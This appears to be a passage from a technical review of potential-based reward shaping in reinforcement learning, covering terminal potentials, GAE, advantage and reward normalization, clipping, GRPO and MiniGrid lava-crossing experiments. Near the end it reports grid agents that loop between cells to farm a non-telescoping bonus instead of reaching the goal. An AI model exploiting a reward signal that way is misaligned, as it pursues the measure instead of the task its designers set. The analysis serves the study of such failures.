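In a longer rollout, the extra γΦ(s_T) also affects earlier steps, with the weights from the first table in this section. Unlike a critic mismatch, this error does not fade with training. If the critic trains on the resulting targets, it learns the error.

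### How a final potential can change the optimal policy

The mistakes above concern advantage estimates, but Grześ showed that a non-zero potential at a terminal state can change which policy is optimal even with exact returns. In his example, one action leads from the starting state to terminal state g₁ with reward 0, and another leads to terminal state g₂ with reward 100. The potentials are 0 at the starting state, 1,000 at g₁ and 10 at g₂. The shaped rewards are therefore 1,000γ for g₁ and 100 + 10γ for g₂, which makes the action leading to g₁ optimal whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

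The return of an N-step episode contains a leftover term, γᴺΦ(s_N), which can change the ranking of policies because the agent's actions affect which state comes last. Grześ's rule removes this term by setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode. If the agent passes through the same state in the middle of another episode, the state keeps its usual potential.

Grześ had earlier proposed setting the entire shaping reward to zero on the final transition, but he explains that this fails because the potential of the second-to-last state stays in the return. In the two-action example, dropping the final shaping term gives returns of −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 for L and 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 for R, so R becomes optimal. Zeroing only the potential of the terminal state gives 0.5 for L and 0.3 for R, which preserves the correct order.

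Grześ proves that without discounting, giving every terminal state the same potential C is harmless, even if C isn't zero, because each episode gains exactly C. With discounting, an episode of N steps gains γᴺC, so a positive C rewards finishing early and a negative C rewards delay. More generally, Bahrpeyma requires that the boundary term not depend on the agent's actions, with zero as the usual choice. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) treats zero terminal potentials as the only requirement for policy invariance in finite episodes.

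Grześ also applies the rule to episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. In his example, two agents play a game that stops after two steps, with possible outcomes worth 10, 9 and −10. A large enough potential on the −10 outcome creates a new Nash equilibrium there, where neither agent can do better by changing its policy alone. This is consistent with the advice to keep the potential at a training time limit, because Grześ's analysis assigns no value after the last state, whereas a learner that bootstraps includes V(s_T) − Φ(s_T), which already removes the final potential.

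In an appendix to *PROMPTMINER*, Li and colleagues suggest that treating the cut as a termination adds a boundary term that may help early learning, "while still leaving the optimal policy unchanged". Grześ's result shows that the optimal policy can change. If the two-action task stops after one step and the learner treats this as a termination, the unshaped returns are 0 for both actions, while the shaped returns are −0.5 for L and +0.5 for R. Shaping makes R the only optimal action, although L is better in the full task.

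The claim does hold if the agent cannot influence the potential of the last state. It matters little for Li and colleagues' completed prompts, because their reward for the final token subtracts the current potential and adds no new one, as the zero rule requires. Only a prompt that is unfinished when the learner updates, every 150 steps, could produce a boundary term. That term could be large, because their potential is on a much larger scale than the reward.

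### Keeping the final potential on purpose

In tasks that give a reward only at a goal, the zero rule gives every failed episode the same shaped return, −Φ(s₀), however close the agent came to the goal. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) therefore keep the final potential in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, so that failed episodes get a higher return if they end in states with higher potential. Their potential is the optimal value function of a simplified version of the task, such as a map that shows only rooms and the connections between them.

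Since this can change the optimal policy, Cipollone and colleagues train two learners on the same experience. One receives the shaped rewards and chooses the actions, while the other receives the original rewards and provides the final policy. They prove that the second learner converges to the optimal policy if it is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. PPO is on-policy, so it cannot be the second learner.

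In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024), Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues object that two learners double the computation and that goal tasks often need only one. They prove that keeping the final potential preserves the ranking of all policies that reach the goal within the time limit. On an eight-room grid from Cipollone and colleagues, a single Q-learner with shaped rewards did better than the two-learner method.

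The theorem does not cover policies that reach the time limit before finishing. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 128 steps, waiting in a state with potential 10 until the limit adds 2.8 to the return, more than a goal reward of 1. If the goal has zero potential and no other state has a potential above the goal reward, an episode that reaches the goal in time always scores higher than one that does not.

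For general tasks, Canonaco and colleagues derive an episode length beyond which shaping does not change the optimal policy. This length grows as the gap between the best and second-best policies shrinks. With γ = 0.99, rewards and potentials between 0 and 1, and a gap of 0.1, the bound is 689 steps. The condition makes sense only for deterministic policies, because a stochastic policy can come arbitrarily close to the best one.

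A final potential can also be non-zero without changing the optimal policy. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, study bonuses for exploration, which can depend on everything the agent has done so far. They prove that the optimal policies survive if, at every step t, the expected value of γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ does not depend on the current action, where Φₜ is the potential at step t and Φ_N the one at the end. One way to meet this condition is to pay the bonus F normally and take it all back on the last step. The final shaping reward is then

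−(γ¹⁻ᴺF₀ + γ²⁻ᴺF₁ + … + γ⁻¹F_N₋₂)

The negative powers of γ offset discounting. For example, with γ = 0.99, the deduction for a bonus given 100 steps before the last step is 2.7 times the bonus. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on later actions.

Forbes and colleagues want the delay because it lets the agent follow the bonuses for a while before it learns that they are worth nothing overall. But if bonuses are usually positive, the delay puts a large penalty on the last step, and the agent may learn that states near the end of an episode are bad, even though the goal is often there. To reduce this effect, they subtract the average bonus at each step. In a grid task where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, PPO with this correction learned to finish in about 51 steps under their strongest bonus. Without it, the agent hardly ever finished within the 640-step limit.

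GAE makes such a delay even longer. It multiplies the later deduction that cancels a bonus from k steps earlier by λᵏ, apart from what the critic contributes. At λ = 0.95 and k = 50, only 8% of the deduction is credited to the action that produced the bonus, and none is if the rollout stops first. Until the critic learns to predict the deduction, policy updates mostly reflect the bonus. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) extends the method to a wider family of conversions and proves that this family includes every potential-based term that preserves the optimal policies.

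### The bonus for reaching a bad ending

Setting terminal potentials to zero has a drawback when the other potentials are negative, as they are when Φ is minus the distance to a goal. A step from s into any terminal state then adds a shaping reward of −Φ(s), which is positive. This bonus is the same whether the agent reached the goal or died, and it is larger the further the agent was from the goal.

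Khabibullaev and Dandekar compare this bonus with the shaping reward for the best possible step forward, in a grid where stepping into lava ends the episode. Their straight-line potential is −d/D, where d is the distance to the goal and D ≈ 8.5 is its value at the start. One step reduces d by at most 1, so a step that does not end the episode earns at most

[d − γ(d − 1)] / D

Halfway to the goal, a step forward earns about +0.12, whereas a step into lava earns +0.5. They prove a similar result for the potential −b/B, where b is the remaining length of the shortest path around obstacles and B is the initial value of b. The step into lava earns at least γ(b − 1)/B more than the best step forward whenever b exceeds 1. With B = 12 and b = 6, the gap is at least 0.41.

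Over a complete episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) = 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so the two outcomes differ only in the original reward, and entering the lava is never optimal. An agent that dies receives the rest of the sum at once, while one that walks to the goal receives it in small amounts.

A correctly shifted critic already includes the +0.5 bonus in its value for s, so the bonus cancels in the TD error. An unadjusted critic's mismatch starts at Φ, so shaping at first raises the advantage of stepping into lava by the full 0.5. At λ = 0.95, it raises the advantage of wandering at the same distance from the goal by only about 0.08. At λ = 1, both advantages would rise by 0.5 in a complete episode, but if the rollout stops 128 steps later, the advantage of wandering rises by 0.36. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that shaping would therefore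 cause more deaths early in training, and they found this in their experiments.

Adding 1 to every non-terminal potential turns the bonus into a penalty. A step into lava halfway to the goal is then penalised by 0.5. The last step into the goal is also penalised, by 1 − 1/B for the shortest-path potential, which cancels most of a goal reward close to 1. The shift also slightly favours running out of time, because it lowers the shaping sum by 1 in episodes that reach a terminal state but by only 1 − γ³²⁴ ≈ 0.96 in episodes that reach the 324-step limit.

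Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the potential of the cells next to the lava by 0.118. This reduces the shaping reward for entering such a cell, but unintentionally raises the shaping reward for stepping from it into the lava, from +0.5 to about +0.62 at the halfway distance. The lower potentials can also penalize the correct path, because the only opening is in the same row as the lava. Giving the lava itself a lower potential than the goal would directly penalize stepping into it, but would also change the returns that the agent is maximizing, as in Grześ's example with two endings.

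## Normalizing advantages across a batch

Once PPO has its advantage estimates, it rescales them before taking a gradient step:

Ãₜ = (Âₜ − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates in a batch or minibatch. The code adds a tiny number to σ to avoid dividing by zero. The shaped and unshaped estimates match on every sample when the shaped critic has the fixed offset, f − Φ. Estimates that match on every sample still match after normalization.

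Any other critic creates a new difference at this step, even where the expected gradients matched before it.

### A difference that depends only on the state

With λ = 1 and complete episodes, a critic that has not absorbed the potential lowers each estimate by its mismatch e(s), which acts as a baseline. After normalization, the shaped advantage is

Ã' = (Â − μ − [e(s) − ē]) / σ'

where ē is the average mismatch in the batch. The new variance is

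σ'² = σ² + Var(e) − 2 Cov(Â, e)

If the mismatch is the same in every state, normalization cancels it completely. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves a related result, that multiplying every reward by the same positive number and adding a constant leaves the normalized returns unchanged. The proof assumes that the constant adds the same total to every return. That assumption fails when returns cover different numbers of steps, as they do when each return runs from its own step to the end of an episode.

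A useful potential varies between states, so its mismatch does not cancel. But in a very large batch, μ' and σ' hardly depend on any single sample, so subtracting μ' acts as another baseline and dividing by σ' multiplies the expected gradient by 1/σ'. *ResT* (2025), a paper on training language models to use tools, derives this for advantages standardized with the true mean and standard deviation of the reward. The expected shaped and unshaped gradients therefore point in the same direction, and the shaped one is σ/σ' times as long. With λ below 1, the mismatch biases the estimates towards some actions, and normalization does not correct this.

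A single mean for all states is a cruder baseline than a separate value for each. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, calculate the cost for models trained on long conversations. A baseline b shared by all states at the same turn adds about

E[‖u‖²(V(s) − b)²]

to the variance at that turn, where u is again ∇ log π, and normalization multiplies the variance by 1/σ². In a shaped task V − Φ takes the place of V. A potential close to the true values makes this extra term small, and a misleading one makes it larger.

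### From 2 to 0.47 in the two-action example

Suppose a batch has one trajectory for L and one for R, with λ = 1 and both critics at zero. It contains four samples: the two choices in s and the only available action in each of l and r.

| Learner and critic | L in s | R in s | l | r | σ | Normalized gap, L minus R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped, V = 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Shaped, U = 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
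| Either, with exact critic | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 2.83 |

The advantage of L exceeds that of R by 0.2 in every row, so without normalization all three learners have the same expected gradient. Normalization divides that 0.2 by very different standard deviations. In the shaped learner with a zero critic, the samples from l and r range from −0.2 to 1 and account for nearly all of the spread. The agent has no choice of action in those states, so these samples contribute nothing to the gradient, but they shrink the update in s by a factor of 4.3.

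Multiplying the potential by ten reduces the gap to 0.055, 36 times smaller than without shaping. A good potential increases the gap. If Φ equals the true values of s, l and r, the shaped learner with a zero critic has the estimates in the last row and a normalized gap of 2.83. The size and quality of a potential therefore both affect how far each update moves the policy.

*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) describes the same suppression in general terms. If σₜ is the standard deviation of the estimates at time step t and σ is the standard deviation over all steps, the normalized estimates at step t have variance σₜ²/σ². In the shaped example, this variance is 0.05 for the first step and 1.95 for the second.

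In the paper, the spread of returns usually falls over an episode because later returns contain fewer rewards. Shaping can reverse this pattern. The gain in potential on entering r and the loss on leaving it cancel in the return from s, but the return from r includes only the loss. In the example, the spread therefore rises from 0.1 at the first step to 0.6 at the second.

The paper's remedy is to normalize each time step separately, with a lower limit on the divisor so that the division does not amplify negligible differences. If the divisor is above that limit, this restores the gap of 2 in the example, because every first step starts in the same state and so has the same mismatch. If a time step includes states with different mismatches, its divisor still depends on the potential.

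### Entropy bonuses, Adam and gradient limits

Changing the length of the policy gradient matters mainly when the update includes other terms. Many PPO implementations add an entropy bonus, β times a measure of how random the policy is, to keep the policy from converging too early. Normalization does not rescale this bonus, so when shaping increases σ, the advantage term shrinks and the bonus becomes relatively stronger.

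If we ignore clipping and hold the normalized gap in state s fixed at g, the bonus balances the advantage when the log-odds of L reach g/β. With an unusually large β of 0.5, the unshaped learner settles at a 98% probability of choosing L, and the shaped learner at 72%. Multiplying the shaped learner's β by σ/σ', here 0.23, restores the original balance. A penalty for moving away from a reference model needs the same correction, because its size does not depend on σ either.

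Adam, a common optimizer for neural networks, divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. This cancels a constant change of scale, so a shaped learner whose gradient is always 4.3 times smaller takes nearly the same steps. Adam does not restore the balance between the policy-gradient term and the entropy bonus, because the two are added together before Adam rescales the gradient.

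The cancellation also fails while the scale is changing. In the example, the normalized gap grows about sixfold, from 0.47 to 2.83, as the shaped critic becomes exact. With default settings, Adam averages squared gradients over roughly 1,000 steps. If the critic learns faster than that, Adam's divisor lags behind the growing gradients and the policy's steps are temporarily too large.

Limiting the gradient's norm reduces differences in scale. Suppose the unshaped policy gradient has norm 1 and the shaped one has norm 0.23. A limit of 0.5 halves the first and leaves the second unchanged, so the ratio between them falls from 4.3 to about 2.2.

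*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) interprets normalization as a changing step size. In some simulated robot tasks, the standard deviation of the raw advantages fell quickly and then levelled off, so dividing by it lengthened the steps over time. In other tasks it rose gradually, which shortened them. Shaping also changes the step size over time, because the part of σ' that comes from the mismatch disappears as the critic learns.

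### Signs and clipping

PPO's clipping depends on the sign of the advantage, which subtracting the mean can change but dividing by σ cannot. In the example, both learners' normalized advantages are positive for L and negative for R. If Φ(s) is 0 instead of 0.5 and the other potentials are unchanged, the shaped estimates become 1, 0.8, 1 and −0.2, with a mean of 0.65. The estimates for both L and R then exceed the mean, and R's normalized advantage is +0.30 instead of −1.

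The first gradient step still favours L, because L's advantage is larger. On later steps over the same data, PPO applies the upper clipping bound to R instead of the lower one.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) give a numerical example of such a shift in *SeeUPO*. A good action has a true advantage of 2 and a bad action has a true advantage of −5. An estimator that adds 10 to both turns these into 12 and 5. They accept that this doesn't affect a plain policy gradient, but conclude that PPO will raise the probability of the bad action by up to 20% instead of lowering it.

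That conclusion considers each action separately and describes a batch in which only the bad action occurs in that state. If both actions occur in proportion to their probabilities under the policy, those probabilities must still sum to 1. True advantages of 2 and −5 average to zero only if the policy picks the good action 5/7 of the time. The clipped objective then stops rewarding increases in that action's probability once it reaches 6/7, with or without the shift.

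The shift does matter when the good action is rare. Suppose its probability starts at 10% and the gap between the two advantages is still 7. With the true advantages, the clipped objective keeps improving until the good action has risen to 28% and the bad action has fallen from 90% to 72%. With 10 added to both advantages, the objective peaks when the good action reaches 12%, because any further increase lowers the probability of the bad action, which now also has a positive estimate. The shift slows learning in this case but doesn't reverse it.

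### Whether normalization preserves the direction

Hu and colleagues also argue that normalizing over a whole batch keeps PPO's convergence guarantee. The mean and standard deviation are fixed while PPO optimizes the policy on that batch, so normalizing would subtract one constant from the objective and divide it by another, leaving its best policy unchanged.

Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, states that the operation "changes the exact gradient direction", though it often helps in practice. The two statements rest on different assumptions. For one batch, subtracting the mean changes the first gradient step, before the division by σ, by

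−μ · (average of ∇ log π over the batch)

This is zero on average by the baseline identity, so the expected direction stays the same. In a finite batch the average is rarely exactly zero, so the direction changes, as Bista says.

Subtracting the batch's mean advantage can improve the update. Suppose the critic outputs zero and a batch contains four first steps, one with L that returned 1 and three with R that returned 0.8 each. Without normalization, the update favours R because R occurs more often. After subtracting the mean of 0.85, L has an advantage of 0.15 and each R has −0.05, so the update favours L.

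Hu and colleagues' argument holds for dividing by σ, but it holds for subtracting μ only without clipping and with an average over all actions. With clipping, subtracting μ changes the objective by more than a constant because some estimates change sign, which is the problem in their example. If the advantages are exact and the batch is large, μ is close to zero and this problem disappears. An unadjusted shaped critic does not meet this condition. Its mismatch can make μ' large, and the state-specific part of the mismatch, e(s) − ē, remains even after subtraction.

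### Small batches and minibatches

In a small batch, the mean and standard deviation depend heavily on each advantage estimate they normalize. This dependence is nearly harmless when PPO subtracts the mean. With N independent samples, each estimate has weight 1/N in the mean, so the subtraction multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/N without changing its direction.

Dividing by the batch standard deviation can change the direction of the expected update. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.9, while B gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so B is better on average. The policy picks each action half the time, and a batch holds two samples. If the batch has one A and one B, normalization gives +1 to the action with the higher reward and −1 to the other, so A receives +1 nine times out of ten. Two samples of the same action contribute nothing to the gradient. The expected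 update therefore favours A. With the true standard deviation it would favour B, because the rare reward of 10 would keep its full weight. *ResT* attributes the problem to batch statistics, which make each sample's gradient depend on all the other samples.

For independent, normally distributed estimates, the relative error in σ is about 1/√(2N), or 9% for 64 samples and 2% for 2,048. Estimates from the same trajectory are correlated, so the real error is usually larger. Bista notes that minibatch statistics are noisier than those of a whole rollout, and suggests this is one reason PPO often trains more stably on large rollouts.

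Minibatches also give different divisors to samples from the same rollout. The four samples in the two-action example can form two pairs in three ways:

| Minibatches | Unshaped gap, L minus R | Shaped gap, L minus R |
|---|---|---|
| (L in s, R in s) and (l, r) | 2 | 2 |
| (L in s, l) and (R in s, r) | 0 | −2 |
| (L in s, r) and (R in s, l) | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1.33 | 0.67 |

In the second row, each minibatch contains two steps from the same trajectory. The unshaped estimates in each pair are equal, so they normalize to zero. The shaped estimate for L in s is below the one for l, and the shaped estimate for R in s is above the one for r, so this split pushes the policy towards R. The shaped learner still favours L on average, but the random shuffle now affects the direction of an individual update. With thousands of samples, updates towards R become much rarer.

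Computing μ and σ once for the whole rollout removes this dependence on the shuffle. Another option is to use a moving average of each over several rollouts. *DEIR* (2023), which trains agents to explore by rewarding novelty, does this with a weight of 0.9 on the old average at each update. The averaged statistics depend less on the current samples, but they can lag behind when the critic quickly learns to account for a potential.

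### Experiments with and without normalization

Qi and colleagues argue against normalizing advantages. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), they trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve. Training ran for 1,500 iterations, each using 1,024 answers in minibatches of 256. A good method should reach almost full reward on such a small set, so a failure would suggest a problem with the optimizer. They also checked for overfitting by measuring accuracy on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, averaged over 32 answers per problem.

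Training reward was similar with and without normalization, but accuracy on the competition problems was higher without it. Qi and colleagues explain that advantages should shrink as a policy approaches the optimum, so that updates gradually stop. Dividing by σ keeps the advantages at full size and amplifies the remaining noise. The largest normalized advantages grew during training, even though normalization fixes the standard deviation at 1. This can happen when a few samples differ from many identical ones. If 1% of estimates are −1 and the rest are 0, each −1 normalizes to about −10.

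On a larger set of about 40,300 problems, Qi and colleagues added normalization back to a version of their method that performed well. The advantages grew less than before, and leaving normalization out gave only modest gains. They suggest that training had not yet converged, which fits their explanation. Their comparisons with a standard critic-based method show bigger improvements, but those runs also limit the critic's predictions to the possible range of rewards, so they do not isolate the effect of normalization.

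*Part I* (2025), a study of common techniques for training reasoning models, reports that the effect of dividing by σ depends on how much rewards vary. When rewards were highly concentrated, σ became very small and dividing by it produced abnormally large gradients, while subtracting only the mean kept training stable. When rewards varied more, both versions worked about equally well.

Earlier results are just as mixed:

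- *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks and Model Scales* (2024) compares PPO with and without normalization over four seeds. Normalization raised the score on IMDB film reviews from 0.77 to 0.89, but lowered it on TL;DR, a summarization task, from 6.06 to 5.94.
- In *DEIR*, normalization sped up learning and exploration on MiniGrid, a set of small grid tasks. On ProcGen, a set of generated video games, it helped early exploration but occasionally left the policy in a local optimum.
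- *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* reports better results on some simulated robots and worse results on others.
- *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) found minibatch normalization harmful for agents that navigate to a target. It proposes two explanations: small standard deviations early in training and noisy statistics later.

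The navigation study also included a second way of normalizing, with results measured by a score that combines success with the directness of the route. With a small network and limited computation, this variant scored 40.1, compared with 32.8 without normalization. With limited data instead, it scored 61.8, compared with 63.2 without normalization, which was reported as a tie. With a larger network, the choice made no statistically significant difference.

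These studies suggest that leaving normalization out is a realistic option, but they do not vary a shaping potential, so they do not measure how much an inflated σ slows a shaped learner. At λ = 1 with complete episodes, leaving it out restores the direction and length of the expected gradient, even while the critic is still wrong. However, without normalization the learning rate must suit the raw scale of the rewards.

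### Reward normalization and reward clipping

Reward normalization comes earlier, before the shaping terms have had a chance to cancel. If the wrapper divides the reward at step k by a changing number cₖ, and the potential at the end is zero, the discounted shaping terms add up to

−Φ(s₀)/c₀ + γΦ(s₁)(1/c₀ − 1/c₁) + γ²Φ(s₂)(1/c₁ − 1/c₂) + …

The first term is a baseline. Each of the other terms is left over because shaping adds a potential divided by one divisor, then subtracts the same potential divided by the next. These terms depend on the states the agent reaches, so they can favour one action over another even at λ = 1.

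In the two-action example, suppose the divisor is 2 on the first step and 2.2 on the second. Without shaping, L leads R by 0.2/2.2, or 0.091. With shaping, the scaled returns are 0.205 for L and 0.159 for R, so the lead is 0.045. The 10% rise in the divisor therefore halves L's lead when shaping is used, and a rise of more than 20% would make R look better.

Such large jumps are likely only at the start of training. If the divisor is the standard deviation of n past values, a new value three standard deviations from the mean increases it by a fraction of about 4/n, which is 0.4% after 1,000 values and negligible after a million. The same drift does more harm when the potential is large, because each leftover term is proportional to Φ.

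If the divisor c stays constant for a whole episode, the shaping terms telescope again, with Φ/c as the potential. The shaped and unshaped learners will still have different divisors unless the code computes c from the original rewards alone and divides both the reward and the shaping term by it.

Bahrpeyma recommends monitoring the task reward and the shaping term F separately, and considering normalizing them separately when the strength of shaping is a deliberate choice. Dividing them by constants preserves the optimal policy, because a potential divided by a constant is still a potential. Subtracting a running mean from F is riskier, because it adds a constant to every step, which rewards or penalizes longer episodes. *DEIR* and the methods it builds on subtract a running mean from their exploration bonuses.

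The choice of divisor also matters. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that dividing rewards by their standard deviation ignores the discount and any constant offset in the rewards. Shaping can increase this standard deviation without changing the ranking of returns, as it did in the market-making experiment.

Clipping rewards is a more serious change because it can remove part of a shaping term. Suppose the potentials in the two-action example are 20 times larger and the code clips rewards to between −10 and 10. The shaped rewards are −10 and 1 for L, and 10 and −19.2 for R. Clipping turns the −19.2 into −10, so R returns 0 and L returns −9. R is now the optimal action in the clipped task, and training the critic further will not correct this. Clipping the original reward before adding F avoids the problem, provided the code does not clip the sum again.

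### Normalization within groups of answers

GRPO subtracts the average reward for the same prompt from each answer's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. With complete returns and zero potential at the end, shaping lowers every answer's return by the same amount, the potential of the prompt. Subtracting the mean removes this shift, and the standard deviation does not change, so the shaped and unshaped advantages match exactly without a critic.

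This match depends on what the code normalizes. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), Wang trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, with a small bonus for improvements in how well they predicted their next observation. The code scored each step by its own reward and pooled all the steps in a group, so the bonuses did not cancel over an episode. When every attempt at a task failed, the bonuses accounted for most of the variation in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancelled the bonus's coefficient and turned tiny differences into large advantages. Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all produced advantages between about ±7 and ±9, and all three runs collapsed. The agent succeeded in 1.0% of its last evaluations when the code divided by the standard deviation, and in 51.6% when it only subtracted the mean. Without the bonus,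 ordinary GRPO reached 49.5% and mean subtraction reached 52.6%, so the bonus itself did not help. Most of these figures come from single seeds. The bonus has the form of potential-based shaping, but its potential depends on the agent's own predictions, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not cover it.

Dividing by a separate standard deviation for each prompt also changes how much each prompt counts. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After division, the two groups have identical advantages, although the reward differences are ten times larger in the first. In a diagnostic experiment, subtracting the mean and multiplying by a fixed factor of 6 gave faster improvement and higher peak rewards than dividing by the group's standard deviation.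 The fixed factor also changes the overall step size, which may account for part of the gain.

Hu and colleagues prove that their convergence argument fails unless every group's standard deviation is 1. This condition is stricter than necessary, since a standard deviation of 2 in every group would only rescale the whole objective. The problem arises when standard deviations vary between groups and prompts share network parameters, because an improvement on one prompt can then outweigh a larger loss on another. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's first reasoning model, describes a compromise that subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole minibatch. All prompts in a minibatch then share one divisor, so small differences within one group stay small relative to larger differences in other groups.

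## What training experiments with shaped rewards have measured

The formulas for λ, rollout cuts and normalization each describe a single update. A training run has thousands of updates, and each one changes the data for the next, so experiments are needed to measure the combined effect. The most informative experiment with PPO is by Khabibullaev and Dandekar, who trained 160 agents with the same settings and varied only the reward and the size of the agent's view.

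### The choice of potential

The agent has to cross a 9 × 9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with a single opening blocks the way. In LavaCrossing, lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The map changes every episode, and the only reward is 1 − 0.9 · (steps / 324) for reaching the goal.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared this sparse reward with two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and one on the shortest path around obstacles. Each combination of reward, task and view had 10 seeds and 3 million training steps, with γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 and 128-step rollouts. They preregistered their main comparisons. Their main measure was the area under the success curve, which lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when an agent learns sooner or ends up succeeding more often. The table gives the averages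 and, in brackets, how many of the 10 runs never learned the task.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) |

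On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential improved on the sparse reward by 0.27 with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and by 0.35 with the smaller one (p = 0.007). These p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons, and the larger-view result is borderline. The straight-line potential showed no clear effect. With the larger view, its 95% interval ran from −0.39 to +0.16, which is consistent with a moderate benefit or a larger harm.

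The unshaped agent's main difficulty on LavaCrossing was finding the opening in the lava line. With the larger view, 88% of its timeouts happened before it had crossed the line. The shortest-path potential leads the agent through the opening, while the straight-line potential often leads it to a closed part of the line. At the end of training, 6% of episodes with the shortest-path potential timed out before the agent crossed, compared with 23% with the straight-line potential.

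This fits the result that shaping with an ordinary critic is like starting the critic at V₀ + Φ. The shortest-path potential rises by about 0.083 per cell towards the goal, which is about seven times too steep, since the optimal value rises by about 0.012. But the potential ranks neighbouring cells correctly, and the correct order seems to matter more than the correct scale, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' chain of ten states.

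The clearest harm came from the straight-line potential on SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, where it lowered the area by 0.12 (interval −0.16 to −0.07). The potential slowed learning, but all 10 runs still learned the task.

Because only the reward differs between these conditions, the results combine the effects of the critic mismatch, λ, rollout cuts and normalization. Changing the size of the agent's view does not isolate the critic's effect either, because the policy receives the same view. The registered test of view size, which compared how many steps agents took from the crossing line to the goal, detected no change in the benefit of shaping. In an exploratory analysis of SimpleCrossing, the smaller view reduced the benefit of shaping by 0.13 for the straight-line potential and 0.28 for the shortest-path potential. Either a critic that learns V − Φ poorly or a policy that follows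 the potential poorly would produce this pattern.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* learns a potential from a model's judgments about which of two images is closer to the goal. To study the effect of wrong judgments, it replaced the model with a labeller of known accuracy and trained a simulated robot arm to open a door, with 20 runs per accuracy level. Accuracies of 60% and above sped up learning. Below 50%, agents tended to do worse at first than agents without shaping, but they learned the task even when every label was wrong. The learner was soft actor-critic, which does not use GAE, so the experiment supports the invariance theorem but does not test the predictions about λ.

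### More deaths early in training

With a negative potential and an unadjusted critic, the formulas predict an early bias towards ending the episode, even by dying. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the share of LavaCrossing episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 training steps:

| View | No shaping | Shortest-path potential | Straight-line potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 0.225 | 0.289 | 0.533 |
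| 5 × 5 | 0.187 | 0.430 | 0.582 |

Both potentials increased deaths, as predicted. The straight-line potential caused many more, probably because it also rewards the agent for walking up to the lava where there is no opening. Both potentials start at −1 and rise to 0 at the goal, so their bonuses for stepping into lava are similar in size and cannot explain the difference.

The measure may exaggerate the difference. An agent that learns quickly spends less of the 500,000 steps dying, and the shortest-path agents learned fastest. Deaths also shorten episodes, so frequent deaths let an agent fit more episodes into the same number of steps.

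With eight copies of the environment, 500,000 steps amount to about 490 rollouts and 78,000 gradient steps, which gave the critic plenty of time to adjust. If the critic received the agent's position as input, it would probably absorb most of the potential well before the end of those steps. Either most of the extra deaths came early, or the critic's limited observations left a lasting mismatch, and the averages cannot distinguish between the two.

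Lowering the potential of cells next to the lava did not make the agent safer. The death rate was 0.563 with this change and 0.533 without it, and the area under the success curve rose by only 0.02. The change increases the bonus for stepping from such a cell into the lava, which is consistent with the death rate not falling.

### Runs that never learned

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested a bonus that does not telescope. It pays the agent for every increase in the straight-line potential but charges nothing for a decrease:

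max(0, Φ(s') − Φ(s))

None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned either task. An agent can collect the bonus repeatedly by moving back and forth between two cells. One round trip takes six actions, including turns, and yields up to 0.118. Repeating it indefinitely has a discounted value of about 2.0, while the reward for reaching the goal is below 1. The trained agents looped in almost every episode. In episodes that timed out, they collected 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 under the proper straight-line potential. This comparison isolates the effect of telescoping. No choice of critic or λ would fix the bonus, because it changes the task.

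The three failures with the shortest-path potential on SimpleCrossing are harder to explain, because this potential does telescope. The three agents also went in loops until time ran out, while the other seven runs reached success rates of 94% to 100%. No unshaped run failed. With only 10 runs per condition, this difference could be chance. If both rewards had the same failure rate, three failures among the 20 runs would all fall in the same group about 21% of the time.

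Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected a small payment that the agent receives at every step. The shaping term splits into two parts:

F = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s')

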